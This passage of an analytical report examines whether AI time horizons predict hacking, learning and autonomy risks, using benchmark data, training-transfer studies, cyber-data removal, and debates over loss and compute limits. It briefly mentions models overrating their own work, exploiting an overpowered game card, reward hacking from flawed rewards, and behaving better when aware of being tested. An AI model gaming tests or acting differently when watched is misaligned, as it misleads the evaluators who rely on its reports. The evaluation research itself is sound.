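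| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 164 (earlier version of the index) | 32.4% | 56.3% |

The four models rank in the same order on FrontierCode as on the RLI. This would happen by chance one time in 24, so it is modest evidence that models that are better at programming also do better at freelance work. Opus 5.5 and Astra swap places on FrontierSWE, but their RLI scores differ by only one project.

The sizes of the gaps between models don't match across the two tests. Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 by 13 points on FrontierCode but completed only eight more freelance projects. Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 by less than four points on FrontierCode but completed 48 more projects, nearly doubling Opus 5.5's total. That lead is much too large to be chance. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing objects in 3D and on screens, and its score on a robotics simulation also rose sharply. The jump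 may therefore come from visual and spatial skills that programming tests barely measure.

Horizons are no better at predicting the newest models' scores. Faisal describes Astra's horizon as a working week, or 40 hours. With that horizon and a β of 0.6, Astra should complete about 75% of projects of median length, but it completed 21% of the index.

The index is relevant to one part of autonomy, because an agent that can do freelance work could pay for its own computing power. The average project was worth $633. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% in July 2026. If it was equally likely to succeed at cheap and expensive projects, it would have earned about $100 per attempt, less than the $150 that the Center for AI Safety allowed it to spend. The same calculation gives $261 at Fable 5.2's success rate. An agent on its own would still need clients, a way to receive payment and a way to tell good work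 from bad.

That last requirement is an obstacle. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output, and improved results by adding a second agent to criticise each draft. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed. An automated judge found that GPT-5.5 had completed 17.9% of projects, while human evaluators found that it had completed 6.3%. Without people to check its work, an agent could continue for weeks on a project that had already failed.

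Long programming projects are easier to check, and software time horizons should predict results on them better. In June 2026, Epoch AI and METR released MirrorCode, in which agents can work for weeks at a time to rebuild existing programs from scratch, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. Bogaart and colleagues reported that the best model had scored 56% by early July. One model's score can't confirm that time horizons predict these results, but it shows that agents could already sustain work on some very long projects with precise goals, months before any model passed 20% on the RLI.

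### Learning from experience

A model that learns on the job could acquire a dangerous ability after evaluators have finished testing it. Epoch AI studies this kind of learning with Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies. In the section used for the test, a player can complete up to 21 objectives, and one playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

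Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported poor first results. Models played the game 10 or 30 times. They could take notes, and they knew that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat and far below an expert's 20 objectives. They repeated the same tactical mistakes and tried few of the possible decks of cards, although the choice of deck can double the maximum score.

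GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which were about a year older, but they started from a higher level and were no better at learning. Software horizons grew quickly over that year, more than tripling between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 alone. So, at least for a while, horizons lengthened without any visible improvement in learning from experience.

That changed in the autumn. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, leading models since GPT-6 Astra have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best person. Epoch AI had recruited 15 people to play under similar conditions, and 13 finished. Astra's first results were higher. According to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's profile page for one of the test's creators, Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human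 player had used the same card. Epoch AI then banned it because it let players skip much of the planning the game is supposed to test.

A model can score high by playing well from the start, so Epoch AI also compares the model's results after ten playthroughs with its results when it gets only two. In July, the difference was close to zero or negative. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three.

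These gains are real progress, but they are not much larger than the effect of changing when an agent's software summarises its history. The software replaces the history with a summary when it gets too long. Doing this sooner raised GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points, nearly three objectives, and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 12. An outside audit also concluded that the test's set-up probably understates how well models can learn, and Epoch AI agreed that the test likely doesn't measure their upper limit.

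Another group of researchers let agents practise in a range of environments for up to 72 hours. Among leading models released since September 2025, they found that learning speed doubled about every three months, close to the recent growth rate of software horizons. This result is compatible with Epoch AI's flat scores in July if agents learn faster in settings that resemble their training. Epoch AI similarly interpreted its early results as a sign that models were still limited by what developers had trained them on.

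Similar growth rates don't show that the model with the longest horizon learns best. Since learning began to appear, Epoch AI has published a specific gain only for Opus 5.5, so no one can yet calculate a correlation between learning and time horizons.

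## Can training raise or lower one capability without the others?

The correlations between time horizons and other scores come mostly from models whose developers wanted them to be good at many things. At least three companies have either trained a model specifically for hacking or tried to limit a model's hacking ability.

### Claude's strengths and weaknesses

Anthropic's Claude models are a well-documented case of uneven ability. Epoch AI found a second component in benchmark scores, after the general factor. Its highest weights are on tests of office work and computer use: The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37) and OSWorld (0.35). Its most negative weights are on a test of video understanding (−0.35), a visual puzzle about falling balls (−0.28) and the hardest tier of the FrontierMath problems (−0.26). A model scores high on this component if it does unusually well on the first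 group and unusually badly on the second.

The five models that score highest on this component are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Random data could produce a component of nearly this size, but it would be unlikely to sort models by company. Release dates don't explain the split, since both groups include models from 2024 and 2025. Claude's weakness is narrower than vision as a whole, because OSWorld also requires models to interpret images of a screen. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic deliberately made Claude this way by concentrating on programming agents. It treats the weakness in advanced maths as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, in which developers have to improve each ability separately.

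Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports a similar profile, using separate indexes for software and maths. Most generations of Claude have scored above their general level in software and below it in maths. Recent models still have the software advantage, but the maths gap may be narrowing, since the maths scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are both within one point of their general scores.

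The two fixed scores that every index shares probably didn't cause the narrowing. If all Claude models were equally weak at maths, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score would hide its weakness and make the measured gap grow as later models improved, but the gap shrank. Still, the indexes can't show whether Anthropic trained its models more on maths or their maths improved along with everything else.

Two hacking tests can also give conflicting comparisons of the same two models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 on several benchmarks.

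| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 66.7% | 63.0% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | 66.7% | 65.6% |
| Cybench (capture-the-flag exercises) | 46.9% | 73.5% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.7% | 91.9% |

In CAISI's results, software repair scores predict CVE-Bench scores well but don't predict GPT-5's 27-point lead over Opus 4 on Cybench. METR's original suite gave GPT-5 a time horizon 1.7 times as long as Opus 4's, which correctly predicted that GPT-5 would score higher on Cybench but overstated the difference on CVE-Bench.

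### Horizons in different fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on nine benchmarks from published scores and measured or estimated human completion times. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, maths contests and software, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. On tests of operating a computer, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. That gap is five to seven doublings, or about two years of progress if horizons double every four months.

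A constant gap between the two kinds of task doesn't weaken a correlation, because it shifts every model by the same distance on a logarithmic scale. But a safety rule that set the same threshold in hours for both would be badly wrong.

Different growth rates are a bigger problem. METR estimated that the time horizon for self-driving was doubling about every 20 months. At that rate, it would grow about 2.3 times in two years, while a time horizon that doubles every four months would grow 64 times. However, the driving data came from Tesla's cars, which use a separate system, so they show that fields can progress at different speeds, but not that abilities within one model can.

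The computer-use estimate is also rough. METR had only overall scores for one of the two benchmarks, OSWorld, so it assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own suite. OSWorld's developers found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures they examined. One missing skill can therefore lower performance on a whole class of tasks, and a model that gained the skill could improve suddenly on those tasks while its software horizon hardly changed. METR listed tests of hacking and biology as possible future work, so its comparison doesn't cover the abilities that matter most for safety.

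### How reinforcement learning targets a skill

Developers often improve a particular skill through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts the same task several times, and a program scores each attempt. One common method, GRPO, then compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Suppose a model attempts a hacking exercise eight times and recovers the flag twice. Each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make text like the successful attempts more likely and text like the failures less likely.

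If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the exercise. Reinforcement learning therefore works only on tasks that a model sometimes completes. A model with better general programming skills will sometimes succeed at harder hacking exercises, so a developer can train it on more of them.

Capture-the-flag exercises suit this method well because a program can check the flag instantly, whereas research judgment has no such check. A developer with enough exercises could therefore train a model's hacking far beyond its other abilities. But the training changes parameters that the model also uses for other work. Practice at debugging, for example, could improve hacking, because both involve reading code and working out why it behaves unexpectedly. Researchers call this transfer between domains.

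### Experiments on transfer

Several studies have trained small models on one subject and tested them on others. In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025), reinforcement learning on maths improved programming scores and training on programming improved maths scores, which supports the view that gains transfer broadly. The results suggested a different cause from an earlier explanation, which was that maths training helps mainly with programming problems that contain maths.

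*ROSS* (2026) found that transfer was mostly in one direction when a 35-billion-parameter model was trained further on successful and failed attempts from its own earlier training. The version trained on maths improved on every programming and instruction-following test. The version trained on programming stayed about level in maths, losing 1.8 points on one competition and gaining 1.6 and 2.7 on two others.

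*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reported a similar asymmetry when models were trained to pick the best of several answers. Training on maths answers made them better at picking programs, but training on programs helped little with maths. The study also found smaller gains from training on code, partly because checks on code are less reliable. A faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests, and a correct one can fail because of its formatting. This less reliable feedback could also help explain why so little transferred to maths.

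Experiments also suggest that skills can be trained separately. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that maths training improved puzzle-solving but often made programming worse. Training on code had opposite effects on versions of the same kind of model with and without prior instruction training. It could make the version without instruction training so rigid in its output that graders couldn't extract its answers to other questions, so some of the loss was in presentation rather than reasoning.

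In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model with four billion parameters gained about 20 points on a maths test whichever of four subjects it was trained on. Its science scores improved less readily from training on other subjects, and its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly when it was trained on those subjects directly. The similar maths gains suggest that the model had already learned much of the maths from its original data, and that further training of any kind helped it use that knowledge. Whether training on one subject improves another would then depend on what the model already knows. Ordinary programming training could make a model better at hacking if its original data included a lot about hacking, but might not if it included little.

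These experiments control the training, unlike comparisons between finished models. But they use models far smaller than the best commercial ones, and they test maths, code and puzzles instead of cyberattacks. They show that transfer is common but uneven. Measuring how much transfers to hacking requires tests on larger models.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI provided one such test in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with far more training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses rose steadily during this extra training. Moonshot AI attributed the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

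Moonshot AI planned to release the model's weights, which can't be recalled once downloaded, so it removed the security data from both stages of training but kept ordinary programming tasks. It then compared this model with a version trained on all the data. Each model received a program's source code, a working copy of the program and a short hint about a recently disclosed weakness, and had three attempts to run its own code on the target. The scores below come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The last column is inferred from the percentages.

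| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed | 81% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data included | 90.5% | 19 |

Training with the security data raised the score 57 points above Kimi K3's, and training without it raised the score 48 points. The released model, which was trained without the data, therefore kept about five-sixths of the gain. Percentages compress differences near 100%, so odds are a fairer measure. The odds of solving a task were 0.5 to 1 for Kimi K3, 9.5 to 1 with the data and 4.3 to 1 without it. On a logarithmic scale of odds, the released model kept 73% of the gain.

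Kimi K3 had probably already learned a lot about security from its original training data, which the later removal didn't touch, and better programming and planning may have helped the new model use that knowledge. Filters also miss some security material, since a discussion of a memory error can teach hacking without mentioning an attack. The result therefore doesn't show that hacking is three-quarters general skill. To separate these causes, a developer would have to start removing security material at the beginning of training.

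The size of the drop is also very uncertain. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, which suggests the test had 21 tasks. If so, the model solved only two fewer when the security data was removed from its later training. A rough 95% interval for the effect of removing the data runs from a gain of about 11 percentage points to a loss of about 30. The evidence is stronger that the model's hacking improved greatly even without that data, because the rise from seven tasks to 17 is much too large to be chance.

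The score on Moonshot AI's own test of long programming tasks rose from 56% to 61%, while the hacking score more than doubled. The two tests may differ in how sharply they separate models, so the gains aren't directly comparable. Still, anyone estimating the change in hacking from the programming score would probably have expected a much smaller increase.

Maier notes that outsiders can't check the hacking results, because Moonshot AI designed the test and ran it privately. Maier also gives no programming score for the version trained on everything, so readers can't tell whether the removal lowered programming ability as well as hacking ability.

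Moonshot AI's test also seems easier than some public ones. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3 gained full control on a third of Moonshot AI's tasks, perhaps because of the hint. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 81% score on Moonshot AI's test therefore doesn't mean it would match the leading models on other tests.

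Kimi K3 may be weak at hacking because of how Moonshot AI trained it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects the results with an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, that Moonshot AI used outputs from Anthropic's Fable as training data. A model trained this way copies only the skills in the outputs it receives, and Anthropic blocks many hacking requests. Training on Fable's outputs would explain Kimi K3's strong general skills and weak hacking, but so would a shortage of hacking data.

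### Anthropic's models without cyber training

Anthropic tried to limit a model's hacking ability before Moonshot AI did. *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, a copy of the company's April 2026 announcement, describes experiments during training to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. Mowshowitz writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the resulting model has better general capabilities than Opus 4.6 but similar cyber ability. Accuracy on one document-reasoning test rose from 57.1% to 80.6%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*.

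This is what we would expect to see if training had separated the capabilities. Barry forecast a software horizon of 15 to 19 hours for Opus 4.7, compared with a measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so we would have predicted some increase in hacking ability from horizons alone. But the difference is only about half a doubling, and measuring the effect of the experiments would require a comparison version trained without them.

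According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks, yet Opus 5 became much better at them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares it with Mythos 5, which scored almost the same on Anthropic's general capability index (161.3, against 162.1 for Opus 5). Anthropic switched off its safeguards for the hacking tests in the table, so blocked requests don't explain the differences.

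| Hacking test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap to Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox, complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

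Opus 5 produced six times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8. This is strong evidence for transfer, because Anthropic avoided cyber training for both models, so a change in deliberate cyber training can't explain the improvement. Both models probably still saw some security material in ordinary programming data, since Moonshot AI found such material in its own.

General ability still predicted the remaining gap poorly. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 have nearly equal general scores, so a line like Barry's would predict nearly equal software horizons. But the odds that an attempt on Firefox produced a working exploit were about seven times as high for Mythos 5. The confidence interval for each general score spans eight or nine points, and Anthropic calculated the two scores from different numbers of benchmarks, so the models' general abilities may differ more than their scores do.

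Opus 5 fell behind Mythos 5 mainly in turning weaknesses into attacks. It found weaknesses almost as often, which suggests that finding them depends more on general programming skill than exploiting them does. AISI found that an early version of Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5 on its simulated networks, taking over one network in eight of ten attempts. Those networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an agent can often advance without inventing a difficult exploit. But Opus 5 did clearly worse than Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench, which also tests long attacks.

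The two models differ in more than cyber training. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz attributes only part of the gap to Anthropic's decision to avoid such training, and suggests that some difficult tasks benefit from a larger model. One of Anthropic's biology tests also suggests a broader difference. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in its first attempt and none in its second, because it repeatedly got stuck checking its own work. If Opus 5 is generally worse at long, open-ended projects, that could also have lowered its exploit scores.

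The two models didn't show the same gap in AI research ability. Anthropic judged them comparable, and Opus 5 did better on three of six automated tasks. On a hard version of a language model training task, Opus 5 sped up training 14-fold, compared with eight-fold for Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff did not think either model was close to replacing its researchers. A developer can therefore build a model that equals another at AI research engineering but is much worse at writing exploits, whether because of its training data or its size.

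Models can also differ greatly in hacking ability when none was specially trained for it. Anthropic says it didn't optimise Claude Sonnet 5 for cyber capabilities. Sonnet 5 completed 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench scenarios, against 24.4% for Opus 4.8 and 33.7% for Opus 5. General improvement can therefore raise hacking ability from almost nothing to a substantial level, and a developer can't rely on leaving out cyber training to keep it low.

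### Training a model specifically for security

Microsoft took the opposite approach with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a model it built on its own security data. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the model reached 96% on CyberGym, a test based on weaknesses in real software, in a system that also uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The specialised model handles about 90% of cases and passes the hardest 10% to GPT-5.4. If the same split applied to the test, the specialised model must have solved at least 95% of its own cases, even if GPT-5.4 solved all the others.

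This suggests that a developer can train a cheap model to do routine security work very well without making it the best general model. The evidence is weaker for serious attacks. CyberGym tests whether models can reproduce known weaknesses, not whether they can turn them into working attacks, and Anthropic has dropped it because the best models score close to the maximum. Microsoft's system still needs a general model for the hardest cases. Testing the specialised model alone on both ExploitBench and METR's software tasks would be a fairer way to find out whether specialised training can separate hacking from general ability.

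## Can one horizon number stand in for several risks?

A safety team could use time horizons to choose which models get expensive tests, clear a model as safe without those tests, or track how fast AI is improving. These uses need very different levels of accuracy, because an error about a single model matters much more in some than in others.

### Screening, clearing and tracking

Suppose an evaluator can run full hacking tests on only half of the models released in a quarter, and wants to catch the 10% that are best at hacking. Choosing at random would catch half of them. If horizons and hacking ability are both normally distributed and their detrended correlation is 0.5, choosing the models with the longest horizons would catch about 84%. At a correlation of 0.9, it would catch more than 99%. Even a moderate correlation is therefore useful for screening, but at 0.5 about one in six of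 the best hacking models would go untested.

Judging a model safe from its horizon requires a much higher correlation, because uncertainty about a single model shrinks slowly as the correlation rises. If the hacking abilities of models from the same quarter have a standard deviation of one doubling, a correlation of 0.5 only reduces it to √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87 doublings. Reducing it to half a doubling requires a correlation of 0.87.

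Horizons can track progress in dangerous abilities even if the detrended correlation is zero, as long as the two keep rising together, because the deviations of individual models partly cancel out. AISI uses its cyber trend this way to inform how governments prepare, and warns against reading any single benchmark result as a precise measure. Two general measures can still differ on the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that growth in its capability index (the ECI) sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

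An unnecessary test costs money and perhaps a few weeks' delay. A missed danger can be permanent, for example if a company publishes the weights of a model that turns out to be good at attacking networks. If a test would reliably reveal the danger, it is worth running whenever:

chance that the model is dangerous > cost of the test / cost of missing the danger

If missing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as having to run the test, the evaluator should test any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. Suppose the danger level corresponds to a horizon of 40 hours, and models' actual ability varies around the level predicted by their horizon with a standard deviation of one doubling of the horizon. The evaluator should then test every model with a horizon above 8 hours. If the standard deviation is half a doubling, the cut-off rises to about 18 hours. An evaluator who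 uses horizons for screening can therefore make up for a weak correlation by testing more models.

### The chance of missing a danger

Now suppose an evaluator wants to clear a model whose horizon predicts that its hacking ability is one doubling below the danger level. The chance that it actually exceeds the level is:

P = 1 − Φ(margin / scatter)

Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. If the margin and the scatter are each one doubling, P is 16%. If the model is also predicted to be one doubling below the danger levels for AI research and autonomous operation, and the three scatters are independent, the chance that it exceeds at least one of the three levels is 1 − 0.84³, or about 40%.

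| | Scatter of one doubling | Scatter of half a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One risk | 16% | 2.3% |
| At least one of three, independent scatter | 40% | 6.7% |
| At least one of three, scatter correlated at 0.5 | 32% | 5.7% |
| At least one of three, identical scatter | 16% | 2.3% |

Correlated scatter makes the evaluator less likely to miss anything, but makes the model more likely to exceed several levels at once. With a scatter of one doubling, the model exceeds all three levels 0.4% of the time if the scatters are independent and 16% of the time if they are identical. In both cases, a model exceeds just under half a level on average.

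In practice, the three predictions will share some of their scatter, because an error in the measured horizon shifts them all at once. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a measurement error of about 0.9 doublings. If each dangerous ability also deviates from the true horizon by 0.5 doublings, independently of the others, the total scatter for each is √(0.9² + 0.5²), or 1.03 doublings, and the correlation between any two is 0.76. The chance of exceeding at least one level is then about 28%.

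These figures are probably too low for three reasons. They assume that the evaluator knows the danger level, which nobody has established for any of these risks. If the level is uncertain by one doubling, the 16% chance for one risk becomes 24%. The figures also assume a normal distribution, in which large deviations are rare, but a company can produce one on purpose by training a model specifically for hacking. Finally, an evaluator who clears ten models, each with an independent 2.3% chance of exceeding a level, has a 21% chance of clearing at least one dangerous model.

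Suppose a horizon is used to predict three independent risks, each with a safety margin of one doubling. The scatter around each prediction would have to be no more than 0.37 doublings to keep the chance that at least one risk exceeds its margin to 1%. If abilities vary between models by one doubling before horizons are taken into account, that requires a detrended correlation of about 0.93 for each risk. No published comparison of horizons with dangerous capability evaluations comes close to demonstrating such correlations. Horizons predict even less about physical hazards such as biological weapons, because none of these correlations involve laboratory skills or materials.

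### Why a single number is attractive

METR gives every model it measures the same tasks, which is cheaper than assembling separate tests and experts for each risk. People outside the field can also understand a number of working hours more easily than a score on an exploit benchmark.

A single agreed number is hard to cherry-pick. Suppose a developer has ten tests, and each has an independent 10% chance of making a dangerous model look safe. There is a 65% chance that at least one will do so, and the developer could publicise that one. If everyone expects the same measurement for every model, people will notice when a developer leaves it out.

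A number would also be more definite than many of the promises AI companies make now. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues recommend measurable risk indicators, each tied to a required level of protection and set with a safety margin. A time horizon could be one of those indicators if the margin is wide enough to allow for the scatter.

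If every decision relies on one horizon number, one failure affects them all. When METR's suite becomes saturated, a rule based on it stops working for hacking, AI research and autonomy at once. Selective training is harder to notice, because a developer can change a model's hacking ability while its horizon stays about the same.

### Pressure on a regulated measure

Developers currently want long horizons because these make their models look capable. If a rule required costly safeguards above a certain horizon, they would have reason to want shorter ones. A company could submit a model with a weak scaffold or a small token budget, or neglect the skills needed for a few of the longest tasks. Removing METR's public tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7.

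Some disputes would arise even if everyone acted in good faith. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was far below 40 hours under one rule for scoring cheating and far above it under the other, so with a 40-hour limit, the choice of rule would have decided whether the model was legal.

AI companies had a similar argument about a different general measure in late 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning:

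loss = −(average of ln p)

A model's loss is lower when it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. A model that always gives that token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor has a loss of zero. Under OpenAI's proposed "common limits" for training, developers would not go below agreed levels of loss until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's expectation that "further transformative capabilities" will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

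That may be close. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as from 2022 to 2025. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached a loss of 0.732 by November, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the debate. At 0.156 a year, OpenAI would take about two and a half months to get from there to 0.70.

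Pachocki's reasons for using loss resemble the case for using a time horizon. Loss summarizes broad ability in one number, saturates less easily than benchmarks, and might provide warning of abilities that nobody is testing for yet. Developers can also measure it earlier, before reinforcement learning begins.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as a limit. The most important is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. The table pairs OpenAI's published losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, as 机器之心 reports them.

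| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Time horizons do reflect this kind of progress. On METR's original suite, o3's horizon was 92 minutes, ten times as long as GPT-4o's. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. METR's horizons for the two differ by a factor of more than 100.

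In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a floor under a model's capabilities but not a ceiling. A measure like that can show that a model needs further tests, but it can't show that a model is safe. Software horizons seem to have the same limitation when used to predict hacking ability. General improvement raised Claude Opus 5's hacking scores even though Anthropic avoided cyber training, so a long horizon is a reason to test. But a model with a short horizon could still be good at hacking if a company trained it specifically for attacks.

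Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the finished product. For instance, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training or train the model on an additional objective. Customers don't pay for low loss. But to get a lower score on a general index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result, and auditors would be more likely to catch the lie.

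Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a company could game a loss limit. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have an infinite loss, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter. Auditors would notice this, but a change in the training objective might also have a legitimate purpose, which makes gaming hard to define. Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit as part of a larger set of rules, since companies could amend the standard as problems appeared. They worry more that unused research advances would build up under the limit and could produce a sudden jump in capabilities if someone lifted or broke it.

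A time horizon is harder to lower than loss, because METR tests the finished model on work customers want done. It is probably easier to lower than an index built from dozens of benchmarks, since it depends heavily on a few long tasks.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, where a single flawed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of the intended goal. Anthropic gave four models the same later training, and the larger ones behaved better in its alignment audit. The score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. But these are only four models, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which could have improved its behaviour. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

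Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well overall but one divides it into 30% more tokens, that model's loss per token is 23% lower. Horizons avoid this problem because every model attempts the same tasks.

Kaplan's preferred alternative also has a weakness, since Anthropic runs the index and most of its benchmarks are private. For the index scores in the table, Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones. This doesn't affect the gap between o3 and GPT-4.5, because both are OpenAI models.

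### Alternatives to one horizon

A separate horizon for each domain would still measure ability in units of time, which are easy to understand, and would remove the need to infer hacking ability from software tasks. AISI's cyber horizons show that this is possible, but each domain would need its own expert timings and a steady supply of longer tasks. The method also needs tasks with a clear pass or fail result, so it would suit hacking and perhaps self-replication better than research judgment.

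A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will use before starting it, so a regulator can use training compute to decide which models need attention before any test results exist. But compute doesn't reflect improvements in training methods. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far fewer. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single run.

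Lowering the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would help for a while. But if better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, then after about two years a model below 10²⁵ could match one that needs 10²⁶ today. A compute threshold can therefore select obviously large models for testing, but a model below it could still be dangerous.

The most promising option is to combine a general index with direct tests of each risk. The index covers more skills than METR's suite, needs no human timings, and can add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate. Direct tests would catch a model like MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which Microsoft built for security work and which might get an ordinary general score. The drawback is that evaluators would still have to run the tests that a proxy is mainly meant to spare them. They could limit this work by using the index to decide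 how thorough the tests should be, while giving every frontier model at least a short test for each risk.

Kaplan proposes such a combination. It would keep loss as an early warning, alongside a general index such as the ECI, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results, including those for models that the public can't use. This access matters because Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on its index, while its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. At the index's recent growth rate of 29 points a year, that gap is almost three months of progress, which a horizon measured on public models would not reflect.

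### How developers use general measures

Anthropic uses its index mainly to look for acceleration. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview puts the index under autonomy evaluations and covers hacking in a separate chapter. Anthropic fitted one line to its models' scores up to a chosen date and another to later scores. *Overview*, a third-party summary of the system card, gives the later slope as 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the date chosen. Anthropic attributed the increase to advances by human researchers and judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for automating research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

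The index could show that progress had sped up, but not who or what caused it. Anthropic's later *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring the cause more directly, by tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

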